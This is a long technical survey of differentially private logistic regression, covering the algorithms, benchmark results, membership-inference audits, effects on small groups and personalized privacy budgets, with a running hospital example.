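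The bolt-on experiments tested logistic regression on MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits, compressed from 784 features to 50), Protein (72,876 training records with 74 features) and Covertype (498,010 training records describing forest land, with 54 features). They compared the bolt-on method with the 2013 and 2014 versions of noisy gradient descent, at privacy budgets from 0.1 to 4 for MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.4 for the other two.

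The bolt-on method was more accurate in every test, by up to a factor of four. On Covertype, it came close to the non-private model's accuracy at about ε = 0.05, while the 2014 algorithm needed about 0.4. On Protein, which suits logistic regression well, the 2014 algorithm was nearly as accurate as the bolt-on method. Because the bolt-on method adds noise at the end of training, it needed about ten lines of new code, and in one comparison it ran two to three times as fast as the other algorithms.

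Its accuracy still depended on its settings. On MNIST at ε = 4, without a regularization penalty and with batches of one, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after 20, because the noise grew with the number of passes. With batches of ten, the 20-pass model reached 71%. With a penalty, extra passes required no extra noise and improved accuracy.

The comparison makes the bolt-on method look somewhat better than it is, because the 2014 algorithm relied on strong composition. The moments method, which Abadi and co-authors published in 2016, needs much less noise for many small steps. The comparison also did not include objective perturbation.

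### A benchmark on thirteen datasets

Iyengar, Near and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, filled both gaps. They tested objective perturbation, the bolt-on method, noisy gradient descent with the moments method, and private Frank-Wolfe, which is designed for models with many features, few of which matter. Their version of objective perturbation stops optimizing once the gradient is small enough and covers the remaining error with a little extra noise, which by default uses 1% of the privacy budget.

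They used nine public datasets and four from the ride-hailing company Uber, with 80% of each for training and 20% for testing. Budgets ran from 0.01 to 10, with δ = 1/n². For each setting they trained ten models and compared the average accuracy with that of ordinary logistic regression. The datasets differ enormously in the number of people per feature:

| Dataset | People | Features | People per feature |
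|---|---|---|---|
| RCV1 (news articles) | 50,000 | 47,236 | 1 |
| Gisette (handwritten digits) | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Adult | 45,220 | 104 | 435 |
| Synthetic-L (artificial) | 10,000 | 20 | 500 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 54 | 10,760 |
| Uber, second dataset | 18 million | 294 | 61,000 |
| Uber, third dataset | 18 million | 20 | 900,000 |

On all four Uber datasets, private models came within 4% of the non-private accuracy even at very small privacy budgets. At moderate budgets, the best private model was within 2% on two datasets, about equal on the third and slightly better on the fourth. Iyengar and colleagues suggest that the noise can act as regularization, which would explain the gain on the fourth.

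Objective perturbation was generally the most accurate method. Private Frank-Wolfe did best on some datasets with thousands of features, when only a few of them mattered to the best model. These rankings use settings chosen by test accuracy, without counting that choice against the privacy budget. This favours methods with many settings to tune, such as noisy gradient descent, so it probably does not explain why objective perturbation did better overall. A version of objective perturbation with every setting fixed in advance did nearly as well as the tuned one.

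### Charging for the tuning

Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, measured how much uncounted tuning had improved the accuracy of noisy gradient descent. In one version they tried ten step sizes and kept the best, without counting the privacy loss from the search. In the other they tuned with Papernot and Steinke's method, using a random number of runs that averaged about 15, and kept the total privacy loss within the stated budget.

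Objective perturbation did not need this, because its noise and penalty followed from fixed rules and its guarantee holds for any weights that meet the stopping condition. Trying different optimizer settings therefore added no privacy loss. The table gives misclassification rates with δ = 0.00001, averaged over ten trials.

| Dataset | ε | Noisy gradient descent, tuning not counted | Objective perturbation | Noisy gradient descent, tuning counted |
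|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 | 15.8% | 16.0% | 16.3% |
| Adult | 1 | 16.5% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Adult | 0.1 | 18.4% | 18.6% | 21.7% |
| Synthetic-L | 8 | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Synthetic-L | 1 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Synthetic-L | 0.1 | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.7% |

At ε = 8, tuning adds almost nothing to the error. At ε = 0.1, it adds about 3 points on Adult and 16 on Synthetic-L, and objective perturbation is clearly the better choice. Noisy gradient descent has the lowest error throughout when the privacy loss from tuning isn't counted, but a hospital could get that result only if it had public data for tuning.

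These figures also update the 2011 experiments, in which objective perturbation had the lowest error on Adult at ε = 0.1, 21.6%. The 2023 version of objective perturbation reaches 18.6%, partly because its guarantee is weaker. It allows a positive δ, and it protects against adding or removing a person rather than replacing one, so its ε = 0.1 may correspond to as much as 0.2 under the 2011 definition.

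### Where the error curve bends

In most of these tests, lowering the privacy budget ε from a high level hardly changes error at first, but lowering it further raises error quickly. For objective perturbation on Synthetic-L, error rises by 0.8 points as ε goes from 8 to 1 and by 4.5 points as ε goes from 1 to 0.1. On Adult, the same two steps raise error by 0.8 and 1.8 points.

Halving ε doubles the noise, which doubles the number of changed predictions. The changes also reach people further from the dividing plane, for whom the exact model was more reliable, so each change adds more error on average. While the noise is small, the added error therefore grows with the square of the noise, and each halving of ε roughly quadruples it. The loss becomes noticeable once the added error is large enough that a halving raises it from, for example, 2 points to 8 rather than from 0.05 to 0.2. Accuracy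 levels off only when the model approaches chance.

The number of people per feature, multiplied by ε, roughly indicates where error starts to climb as ε falls. On Adult and Synthetic-L, the product is 435 and 500 at ε = 1, just before the climb begins. The bolt-on method came close to the non-private model on Covertype at ε = 0.05, where the product is about 460. For the second Uber dataset, the product reaches 450 at ε = 0.007, below the smallest budget that Iyengar and colleagues tried, which fits the small losses they found there. For the hospital with 10,000 patients and ten features, it reaches 450 at ε = 0.45.

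This is a rule of thumb from three datasets. It is least reliable when d is large, because Gaussian noise grows with √d rather than d, and data with thousands of features often vary in only a few directions. The effect of n is better established, because the noise at a fixed penalty depends on the product nε.

Models with many classes use up the privacy budget much faster, because they have a full set of weights for each class. Jayaraman and Evans (2019), in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, trained logistic regression on Purchase-100, which sorts customers into 100 groups by their purchases of 100 products. The non-private model, with 10,000 weights and 10,000 people in the training data, classified 69.5% of new customers correctly. Noisy gradient descent needed an ε in the hundreds to come near that. At ε = 1000, its accuracy was about 68% with the best accounting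 method, 61% when the ε of each pass through the data was added up, and 34% with strong composition, which is a poor rule at such large budgets.

### Guessing who was in the training data

Jayaraman and Evans also measured how much the trained models leaked about their training data. They used membership inference, in which an attacker who has a person's record and access to the model tries to tell whether the record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced this attack for machine learning services in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. If a model was trained on a diabetes clinic's patient records, membership alone can reveal a diagnosis.

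The simplest version of the attack guesses "member" if the model's loss on the record is below the average training loss. It works to the extent that the model fits its training data better than new data. Jayaraman and Evans defined leakage as the share of members flagged minus the share of non-members flagged, so perfect detection gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.

Besides Purchase-100, they used 10,000 training images from CIFAR-100, a set of pictures of 100 kinds of object, reduced to 50 features. The non-private model correctly classified 22.5% of training images and 15.5% of new ones. At ε = 1000, leakage was about 0.10. The attack flagged 9,196 of 20,000 images as training images, and 5,084 of these were, so 55% of the flags were correct. Without any noise, 56% were correct. On Purchase-100, about 60% were correct at ε = 1000 and about 62% without noise.

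Pure differential privacy limits this leakage to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9999 at ε = 10. At ε = 1000 the guarantee therefore gives essentially no protection, but the attack still found little leakage. The noise doesn't explain this, because the attack did almost as badly without it. A logistic regression trained on 10,000 records does not memorize much that this attack can use, though a stronger attack might find more.

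The study also compared several rules for adding up privacy losses, which require different amounts of noise for the same ε. On CIFAR-100, the tightest rule at ε = 10 gave about the same accuracy and leakage as simple addition at ε = 500, because the two runs used similar amounts of noise. If a data holder uses a tighter rule to report a smaller ε for the same noise, people's exposure does not change. If the holder keeps ε fixed and reduces the noise, accuracy and leakage both rise, as they did with warfarin.

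### Auditing the guarantee

Ordinary membership attacks target typical people, while differential privacy protects even the most exposed person in the worst dataset. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) designed an audit that comes closer to the definition. They train 500 models on each of two datasets that differ in k records, and count how often a model passes a certain test. If a model passes with probability p on one dataset and p′ on the other, no guarantee with an ε below log(p/p′)/k can be correct.

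The counts are subject to chance, so the calculation uses cautious estimates of p and p′ that hold with 99% confidence. If 300 of 500 models pass on one dataset and 200 of 500 on the other, with k = 1, the raw estimate of ε is 0.41 and the cautious one is about 0.17. Even if the test separated the two sets of models perfectly, 500 runs per dataset would be too few to show an ε above 4.54.

The records that differ must change the model detectably. Earlier attacks of this kind used records with very large gradients, which noisy gradient descent cuts down to the cap C. Jagielski and colleagues instead found the direction in which the existing records vary least and inserted k copies of a record along it, with the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The other records barely constrain the weights in that direction, so even a capped gradient has a detectable effect.

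The audit tested logistic regression and small neural networks on two classes of clothing images, two classes of photographs, and Purchase-100. It found 2.5 to 1,500 times as much leakage as membership inference did. Most of the measured values were still about 7 to 12 times smaller than the guaranteed ε. For one neural network on Purchase-100 with a guaranteed ε of 4, the audit measured 0.46 and membership inference measured 0.04.

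This gap has several causes. The attack may not be the best one, and the cautious estimates lower its score. The accounting for noisy gradient descent also assumes an observer who sees the weights after every step, while the audit used only the final model. Finally, the guarantee covers datasets much worse for privacy than those the audit used.

Output perturbation at the hospital shows how much the last reason can matter. At ε = 1 the noise has to hide a change of 0.02 in the weights, ten times what a typical swap of patients causes. For a typical swap, the output therefore changes an observer's odds between the two datasets by a factor of at most e^0.1, as if ε were 0.1. A patient with a rare condition might have a feature that equals 1 for them and 0 for everyone else. Reversing this patient's diagnosis moves the weights by about 0.01, so the effective ε is 0.5, five times that of a typical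 patient. The audit's inserted records were easy to detect for the same reason.

The measured values are lower bounds that a better attack can only raise, so a hospital should not quote them as its privacy level. Refinements in accounting had already cut the provable ε by factors of more than 1,000 compared with simple addition, and an audit that comes within a factor of ten or so of the provable ε shows that no comparable gain remains. Later audits covered a wider range of algorithms. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) argues that the 2020 test is hard to apply to other methods because it depends on the loss at one inserted record. Its experiments on logistic regression include an older attack that adjusts records step by step until training produces weights the attacker chose.

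### Why small groups lose more

The accuracy figures in these benchmarks are averages over all test cases, so they can hide a loss of accuracy that falls mostly on a few people. The 2011 results on Adult hint at this. With a penalty of 0.03, even logistic regression without noise misclassified 24.78% of people, almost exactly the share who earn more than $50,000. The model evidently predicted "no" for nearly everyone, so it was right about almost all the lower earners and wrong about almost all the higher ones.

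A strong penalty affects small groups in a similar way. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients had diabetes during a pregnancy, and a feature is 0.5 for them and 0 for everyone else. Suppose also that the correct weight on this feature is 2, which adds 1 to these patients' scores. Near the minimum, their data pull the weight towards 2 with strength about 100 × 0.5² × 0.2 = 5, where 0.2 is a typical value of p(1 − p). The penalty pulls it towards zero with strength nΛ.

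Without privacy, the hospital might choose Λ = 0.0001, so nΛ = 1. The weight is then about 5/6 of its correct value, and the feature adds 0.83 to the score. With Λ = 0.01, which suits private training, nΛ = 100. The weight falls to about 5% of its correct value, and the feature adds only 0.05. If the feature applied to 5,000 patients, their pull would have a strength of 250, and the feature would still add about 0.7.

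If a patient in the small group has a score of −0.5 from the other measurements, the correct total score is 0.5, which means a 62% chance of diabetes. The private model predicts no diabetes and is wrong 62% of the time, while the correct model would be wrong 38% of the time. If all 100 patients in the group were in this position, the error rate would rise by 24 percentage points within the group but by only 0.24 points across the hospital. A benchmark that reports a single accuracy figure would not reveal the increase within the group.

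Weakening the penalty only replaces the bias with noise. With objective perturbation at ε = 1 and Λ = 0.0001, the random error in the small group's scores has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the adjustment the model should learn. For the group of 5,000 it would be about 0.02. The small group would need roughly 460 members to reduce its random error to 0.25.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. At ε = 0.01, the earlier lower-bound argument for groups of 1/ε patients applies to this group of 100, so no private method can reliably learn the direction of the effect. At ε = 1, the same group could shift the odds of a result by a factor of up to e^100, so the definition leaves ample room to learn it. The loss in the example at ε = 1 therefore comes from the training method, which uses the same penalty and noise scale for every direction, however few people a direction describes.

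## More accurate methods under one shared budget, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have reduced several of the accuracy losses caused by the training method rather than by the definition of privacy, while still giving everyone the same ε.

### When extra features cost nothing

The 2014 lower limit of order √d/(nε) assumes a cap on the length of the weights. Song and colleagues removed the cap and proved a bound for noisy gradient descent that depends on the rank of the data instead of d. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the feature vectors vary. If a hospital records 1,000 genetic markers, and each is a fixed combination of the same ten measurements, d is 1,000 and the rank is 10.

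The proof relies on the form of the loss. Each patient's gradient is a multiple of that patient's x, so all gradients lie in the ten directions that the data occupy. The Gaussian noise goes in all 1,000 directions, but the other 990 are perpendicular to every patient's x, so noise there changes no score. Only the noise in the ten occupied directions raises the loss. With rank r and best weights of length ‖w‖, the average increase in training loss is at most

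‖w‖ √(1 + 2r log(1/δ)) / (nε).

For 10,000 patients, weights of length 2, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is 0.003 at rank 10, however many features there are. If the 1,000 markers varied independently, it would be 0.03. These figures are for privacy defined by adding or removing one person, and they roughly double if it is defined by replacing one. The proof uses n²ε² steps, or 100 million passes through the hospital's records, so it shows what is possible but isn't a practical method.

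The argument would not hold if the length of the weight vector were capped. Noise in the 990 useless directions makes the vector long, and shortening it to the permitted length also shrinks the ten useful components.

The shape of the noise also affects accuracy. In output perturbation with the hospital's usual settings, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, Gaussian noise has a length of about 0.31 within the ten occupied directions, whether d is 10 or 1,000. The noise for pure differential privacy has a total length proportional to d, so its part in those directions grows from 0.2 at d = 10 to about 2 at d = 1,000, which is the length of the weight vector. Song and colleagues saw the same difference for noisy gradient descent. They padded a genetics dataset, Cod-RNA, with features that were zero for everyone and trained logistic regression at ε of about 5. As they added features, test accuracy stayed flat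 with Gaussian noise but fell with the noise for pure differential privacy.

Real data rarely have exactly low rank. A little measurement error in each marker raises the rank to 1,000 but hardly changes any prediction, so the bound is pessimistic for data that are only approximately low-rank. The bound also assumes that the best weights are finite. If a plane separates the two classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss, so no best vector exists without a penalty. The matching lower bound uses the loss |w·x − y|, so it doesn't rule out a better result for logistic regression.

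Because the rank can't exceed n, the bound also limits the privacy error when there are far more features than patients. On new patients, ordinary sampling error is of order ‖w‖/√n, and the privacy error is at most about √log(1/δ)/ε times as large, or 3.4 times at ε = 1, ignoring constants. Prateek Jain and Abhradeep Thakurta proved a similar dimension-free bound for output and objective perturbation in 2014. The rank bound is tighter when the rank is well below n. Later extensions to other convex losses need public data to find the directions in which the gradients lie.

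### Objective perturbation with less noise

Kifer and colleagues' 2012 analysis of objective perturbation with Gaussian noise was safe but loose. Redberg and colleagues replaced it with one that follows the whole distribution of the privacy loss. If the noise vector b has standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the privacy loss from adding or removing one patient is at most

−log(1 − 1/(4nΛ)) + 1/(2σ²) + |z|/σ,

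where z is a standard normal draw. The first term accounts for the determinants in the original proof and is 0.0025 for the hospital. The other two are what a data holder would pay for adding Gaussian noise to a finished number, except for the absolute value, which at most doubles δ.

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the 2012 formula requires σ of about 10.1, while the new one requires about 3.9. The noise therefore moves the weights about 2.6 times less. Small amounts of noise add error in proportion to their square, so the added error falls by a factor of nearly seven. Better accounting can reduce σ little further, because when the loss is linear, objective perturbation is the same as adding Gaussian noise to the finished weights, which requires σ = 3.7.

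The analysis also corrected a mistake that earlier proofs had overlooked for a decade. The proof has to limit how far b points along the gradient of the added patient's loss, but that gradient depends on the published weights, which depend on b. In two-class logistic regression, the gradient always points along the patient's x, so its direction is fixed before anyone draws b, and a single normal draw describes how far b points along it. For losses without this structure, the gradient could turn towards b, and the privacy loss would then grow with d.

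Other noise distributions might still beat the Gaussian. Selvi, Liu and Wiesemann (2024), in *Differential Privacy via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, computed near-optimal noise numerically for single published numbers. In one example, its standard deviation was 14% below that of the best Gaussian. That example uses δ = 0.2, which is far too large for medical records, and the method doesn't yet cover whole weight vectors.

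Objective perturbation also used to require a loss whose gradient has a known bound, which excludes the squared error of linear regression. Noisy gradient descent avoids this requirement by clipping, which shortens long gradients. Redberg and colleagues applied clipping to the loss in objective perturbation. They showed that the convex loss with these clipped gradients curves no more sharply than the original, so objective perturbation can minimize it directly.

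Too low a cap on gradient length still leaves a lasting bias, and Song and colleagues constructed a logistic regression problem in which any cap below 1/4 does so. They also proved that with three or more classes, the shortened gradients are not the gradients of any single loss function, so the trick does not work there.

Objective perturbation also takes less computing time. Noisy gradient descent needs on the order of n² gradient evaluations to reach the best possible worst-case loss, while objective perturbation needs about n log n because it draws its noise once and can then use any fast optimizer. For the hospital, that is roughly 92,000 evaluations instead of 100 million, leaving out constants. Running the optimizer closer to the exact minimum also reduces the extra noise needed to cover the remaining error, and the only drawback is the added computing time.

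Redberg and colleagues' comparison favoured objective perturbation once tuning counted against the privacy budget. They set the penalty by a fixed rule, choosing the weakest one that kept σ within 1.3 times the value for plain Gaussian noise. At ε = 1, this rule gives the hospital a Λ of about 0.00013, which is too weak to shorten the weights noticeably. Both methods used a form of accounting that is not the tightest available for noisy gradient descent, because the best results on private tuning are stated in that form. The comparison tuned only the step size, and tuning more settings would have used more of the budget.

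### Newton steps

Gradient descent uses one step size for all directions, so it is slow when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the curvature is 0.025 in one direction and 0.001 in another. With a step size of 4, the standard safe choice for logistic regression, each step covers 10% of the remaining distance in the first direction and 0.4% in the second. Covering 97% of the distance takes 33 steps in the first and 875 in the second.

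Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction. It reaches the minimum of an exactly quadratic loss in one step, and a handful of steps are usually enough for the logistic loss. The steps share one privacy budget, so the noise in each step grows with the square root of the number of steps. Each step largely overwrites the noise of the step before, so the final error depends mainly on the noise in the last step. That noise is 1.7 times as large with three steps as with one, and would be ten times as large with a hundred.

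Dividing by the curvature creates a new leak, since the curvature is itself calculated from the records. Where it is close to zero, one patient can change the quotient a lot. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Differentially Private Convex Optimization via Second-Order Methods*, handle this with two doses of noise. Each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and add Gaussian noise.
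2. Compute the curvature matrix, and raise its small values to at least a floor λ₀ (or add λ₀ to all of them).
3. Divide the noisy gradient by the adjusted curvature.
4. Add a second dose of Gaussian noise, proportional to the length of the noisy gradient, and move the weights.

The second addition of noise shrinks as training approaches the minimum, because the gradient shrinks too. Doubling the floor λ₀ cuts this noise roughly fourfold but discards more of the curvature information. The algorithm chooses λ₀ at each step from a private estimate of the total curvature, and λ₀ falls as the dataset or the privacy budget grows.

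Newton's method can also overshoot. At a score of 4, the logistic loss has a curvature of only 0.018, so a step based on it may go much too far. One variant instead uses 0.12, the curvature of a parabola that lies above the loss everywhere. Ganesh and colleagues prove that this variant converges from any starting point if the loss curves enough at its minimum. For the variant that uses the true curvature, they prove convergence only from starting points near the minimum. In that proof, the error due to privacy again depends on the rank of the data and not on d.

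They tested both ideas at budgets from 0.01 to 10, with δ = 1/n², and measured the excess training loss. The Newton method had the lowest loss almost everywhere, and noisy gradient descent came closest to it. The clearest gain was in speed, which the table shows as the running time of noisy gradient descent divided by that of the Newton method.

| Dataset | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Newton running time |
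|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1a | 4.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 30.6 | 2.5–4.2 seconds |
| Synthetic | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 0.2 seconds |
| Adult | 12.1 | 11.8 | 22.2 | 38.2 | 6.8–8.1 seconds |
| Covertype | 24.2 | 19.9 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 2.9–3.6 seconds |

They chose the number of steps for each method by looking at the results, without counting that choice against the privacy budget. They used the standard step size for noisy gradient descent. To check whether a better step size would close the gap, they also gave gradient descent the ideal step size at every step, which no private method could know. The Newton method still converged faster.

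The artificial data, which are spread evenly in all directions like the hospital's patients, showed some of the smallest speed gains. If the hospital used three steps and spent half its budget on the gradients, the noise in the last step would move its weights by about 0.17, compared with about 0.07 for objective perturbation under Redberg and colleagues' rule. Ganesh and colleagues compared their method with the 2019 version of objective perturbation, which used the looser accounting, so their ranking of the two methods may no longer hold.

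### Rescaling with public second moments

All of these methods assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, and a hospital without good outside knowledge may scale its data using limits that are far too wide or too narrow. *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments* (Cao, Bi and Zhang, 2026) takes the scale from a public sample. The method needs only the sample's second-moment matrix, which contains the average product of each pair of features, and the sample can be small, on the order of d people.

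The method multiplies each private vector x by the inverse square root of this matrix, which leaves the features nearly uncorrelated and about equally variable. For example, two nearly identical glucose readings become one measurement of their common level and another of their difference. The method then shortens any vector longer than √(d(1 + log(2n/q))), where q is a small failure probability. This radius depends only on d, n and q, so it reveals nothing about the private data. With d = 10 features, n = 10,000 patients and q = 0.05, the radius is 11.8, while a typical rescaled vector has length 3.2, so the method shortens almost no records.

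Training then takes Newton steps with noise added to both the gradient and the curvature matrix, and the method converts the result back to the original scale. Cao and colleagues adjust the penalty so that, without noise or clipping, the answer exactly matches ordinary regularized logistic regression. Their error bound does not depend on the smallest variation in the original features, a term that can make the bound for purely private Newton steps enormous.

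The accuracy result assumes that public and private records come from the same distribution, with extreme values about as rare as under a bell curve. If the public sample came from a younger population, the rescaling would fit the private records badly and reduce accuracy. The privacy guarantee would still hold, because the cap on the length applies whatever the matrix is.

The result also needs a lot of private data. Ganesh and colleagues had avoided adding noise directly to the curvature matrix because that noise grows with d. For the hospital at ε = 1, with three steps, the noise would exceed 0.3 in some direction, while the curvature after rescaling is at most 0.25, so the noisy matrix could send a step in the wrong direction. With a million patients, the noise would be about 0.005. In simulations of linear regression with ten features and 200 public records, the rescaled method was consistently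 more accurate than the same method without public data.

### Mixing the records

*The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism* (Lev, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) releases a scrambled dataset instead of noisy model weights. The method multiplies the table of n records by a random normal matrix and adds Gaussian noise, so each of the k new rows is a noisy, randomly weighted sum of all n records. Anyone can fit a regression to these rows as post-processing.

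The patients partly hide each other. If the data already vary a great deal in every direction, one more record hardly changes the distribution of a mixed row. Lev and colleagues measure this with a number γ: the smallest total variation of the data in any direction plus the variance of the added noise, divided by the square of the longest possible record. The privacy loss is then approximately

ε = k/(2γ²) + √(2k log(1/δ))/γ.

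A hospital with varied data can therefore add little or no noise. It must first privately estimate how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least, with a safety margin, and this uses part of the privacy budget. If the data barely vary in some direction, the added noise must provide all the privacy protection.

The mixed rows preserve sums of products, which is all linear regression needs. For logistic regression, Lev and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic, as the functional mechanism did in 2012, but they fit the quadratic over a range of scores that must cover everyone in the data. This is again a linear regression on the labels, so the choice of quadratic mostly rescales the weights and has little effect on yes-or-no predictions.

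Using more mixed rows represents the data more accurately but reveals more about it. At ε = 1, the hospital's data have just enough variation to allow about 2,000 mixed rows with almost no added noise. The error from mixing would then change roughly 7% of predictions, compared with 1% for objective perturbation. A larger dataset reduces this error quickly, because the variation grows with n and the permitted number of rows grows with the square of the variation.

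Lev and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of image classifiers, after training the rest of the network privately, using pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. Mixing was faster and more accurate than objective perturbation. They chose k by a search at the largest ε and did not say that the search was private, so the reported accuracy gain may be somewhat too high.

### Confidence intervals for the weights

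A medical researcher usually wants to know how certain a weight is. Ordinary confidence intervals cover only sampling error, the slight variation in weights that would come from using another 10,000 patients. Private weights also contain the noise added for privacy. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Empirical Risk Minimization* (Wang, Kifer and Lee, 2019) presents intervals that cover both.

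For objective perturbation, let v be the published weights and w₀ the weights that the same penalty would give with unlimited data. The slope of the tilted objective is zero at v. Near v, the slope at any other point is approximately the curvature matrix H times the distance, so the slope at w₀ is about H(w₀ − v). That slope is also an average over n random patients plus the tilt b/n. By the central limit theorem, the average is close to a normal draw G divided by √n. Putting the two together gives

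v − w₀ ≈ −H⁻¹(G/√n + b/n).

The distribution of b is public, but H and the covariance of G depend on the records, so the hospital has to estimate them with added noise. It splits the budget between the weights and these two matrices, which makes the weights less accurate.

For the hospital at Λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the standard deviation of each weight is about 0.046 from sampling error and about 0.020 from the privacy noise. A 95% interval that ignores the noise would contain the right value about 93% of the time. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.21, and the interval would contain the right value only about a third of the time. A researcher could report that blood pressure has a clear effect when the published weight is mostly noise. At a fixed penalty, sampling error shrinks as 1/√n and the privacy noise as 1/n, so the problem becomes smaller in large datasets.

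Even correct intervals surround w₀, which the penalty has shrunk towards zero. In this example it has shrunk by about 30%, so the interval may miss the effect that an unpenalized regression would estimate.

Wang and colleagues found shorter intervals for objective perturbation than for output perturbation under pure differential privacy. Under concentrated differential privacy, a relaxation that measures privacy loss by ρ, output perturbation did clearly better. The second result is weak evidence about the methods in general, because output perturbation switched to Gaussian noise while objective perturbation kept the noise designed for the pure guarantee. They also halved the share of the budget that the original algorithm reserves for the determinants.

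### Software

The packages in common use mostly implement the older algorithms.

| Package | Language | Algorithm for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| DPpack | R | Output or objective perturbation, as in 2011 |
| diffprivlib (IBM) | Python | Objective perturbation, adapted from the 2011 version |
| Opacus | Python, with PyTorch | Noisy gradient descent on random batches |
| TensorFlow Privacy | Python, with TensorFlow | Noisy gradient descent; also the bolt-on method |

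DPpack and diffprivlib suit a small model such as the hospital's, since the user mainly has to choose ε, the penalty and the limit on the data. If the user sets no limit on record length, diffprivlib takes one from the private data and warns that the privacy guarantee no longer holds. Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy are general tools for neural networks. They treat logistic regression as a one-layer network and leave the user to choose the cap, step size, batch size and number of steps. Redberg and colleagues used Opacus for the noisy gradient descent in their comparison. Lev and colleagues have published code for the mixing method.

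## Giving each person their own privacy budget, 2015 to 2026

The methods described so far protect every patient with the same ε, but people differ in how much privacy they want. *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Alaggan, Gambs and Kermarrec, 2015) cites a 2004 poll that classified 34% of people as very concerned about privacy, 23% as unconcerned and 43% as in between. If a hospital uses a single ε and has to satisfy its most cautious patient, it must add as much noise for everyone as that patient requires. Since about 2015, researchers have studied guarantees in which each person i has their own budget εᵢ.

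### The definition, and why a budget can't change with the record

A training method M satisfies heterogeneous differential privacy if, for every person i, every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only in person i's record, and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^(εᵢ) · P(M(D′) ∈ S).

In *Conservative or Liberal?*, Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015) independently arrived at nearly the same definition, which they called personalized differential privacy. *Variation of privacy loss (V)* lists the two notions as equivalent. When a data holder makes several releases, each person's budgets add up separately.

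Suppose 5,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients ask for ε = 0.1 and the other 5,000 accept ε = 1. By the earlier calculation, a 50% suspicion about a patient can rise to at most 52.5% in the first group and 73% in the second.

The definition changes a person's record but keeps their budget fixed. Treating the budget as part of the record would extend the guarantee to replacing a patient who asks for 0.1 with one who accepts 1, and the stricter of the two budgets would limit the change in the output. Cyffers and Ziani (2026) prove in *Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* that this would make personal budgets almost useless. They credit the result, which had circulated for years without a published proof, to Kobbi Nissim, Salil Vadhan and David Xiao.

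Let ε* be the strictest budget, and let D and D′ differ in one person's record and budget. Make a third dataset D″ by replacing that person with someone whose budget is ε*. The stricter of the two budgets that differ between D and D″ is then ε*, so the probability of any output differs between them by at most a factor of e^ε*. The same holds for D″ and D′. The probabilities under D and D′ therefore differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε*), whatever budgets the two people chose, so everyone's privacy loss is at most twice the strictest budget.

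The argument works even if nobody in the data has chosen ε*, as long as the hospital would accept such a request. If patients may enter any positive number, the published weights can't depend on the data. The budgets must therefore be fixed separately from the records. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that people choose a budget when they join a service, before they have produced any data. They also expect the budget to reflect who someone is rather than what their record contains. A politician, for example, may want more privacy for an ordinary browsing history than other people do.

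### When the choice of budget reveals something

A patient's choice of privacy budget may well depend on their medical record. Suppose 60% of patients with diabetes and 10% of the others ask for a strict budget of ε = 0.1, and an observer initially thinks a particular patient has a 10% chance of having diabetes. If the observer learns that this patient asked for the strict budget, that probability rises to 40%, although the budget was supposed to keep it below 11%.

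The standard definition doesn't prevent this. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025), in *Managing Correlations in Data and Privacy Demand*, point out that a method that publishes the list of budgets satisfies it, because the list doesn't change when a record does. (This is Syomantak Chaudhuri, not Kamalika Chaudhuri, who helped develop objective perturbation.) They also give an extreme example in which everyone with a sensitive condition demands total privacy and everyone else demands none. An average weighted by budget, with noise added, then comes out noisy only if everyone has the condition, so a noisy result reveals the whole dataset.

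The remedy is to compare datasets with and without a person. Adding someone with record x and budget ε may change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The hospital keeps the budgets secret. Loose budgets remain useful despite the doubling argument, because replacing one person with another is now a removal followed by an addition. Exchanging a patient with budget 1 for one with budget 0.1 may therefore change the probabilities by up to a factor of e^1.1. A patient with a budget of 0.1 knows that the published weights would have been almost as likely if they had not taken part.

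Other researchers have looked for ways to limit what the budgets reveal. *Hybrid-PDP* (2026) gives the example of employees with low performance scores who prefer small budgets. It proposes publishing several decoy copies of each person with different budgets, without revealing which copy has the real budget.

Economists and computer scientists met the same difficulty when they studied how to buy data from people who put a price on their privacy. Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth showed in 2011 that if these prices have no upper limit and are themselves sensitive, a buyer who compensates everyone with finite payments can't even distinguish a population in which everyone has a condition from one in which nobody does. *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals* (Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao, 2014) extended this result to guarantees with δ > 0 and to observers who see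 only the published count, provided the buyer also gives people no reason to misstate their price.

They avoided the result by assuming that the link runs in one direction. With HIV status, for example, people who test positive are likely to value privacy at least as much as people who test negative. Their method gives perfect privacy to anyone whose price is too high, and its count is off by at most the number of such people plus an error of order 1/ε.

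### Dropping, sampling and shrinking

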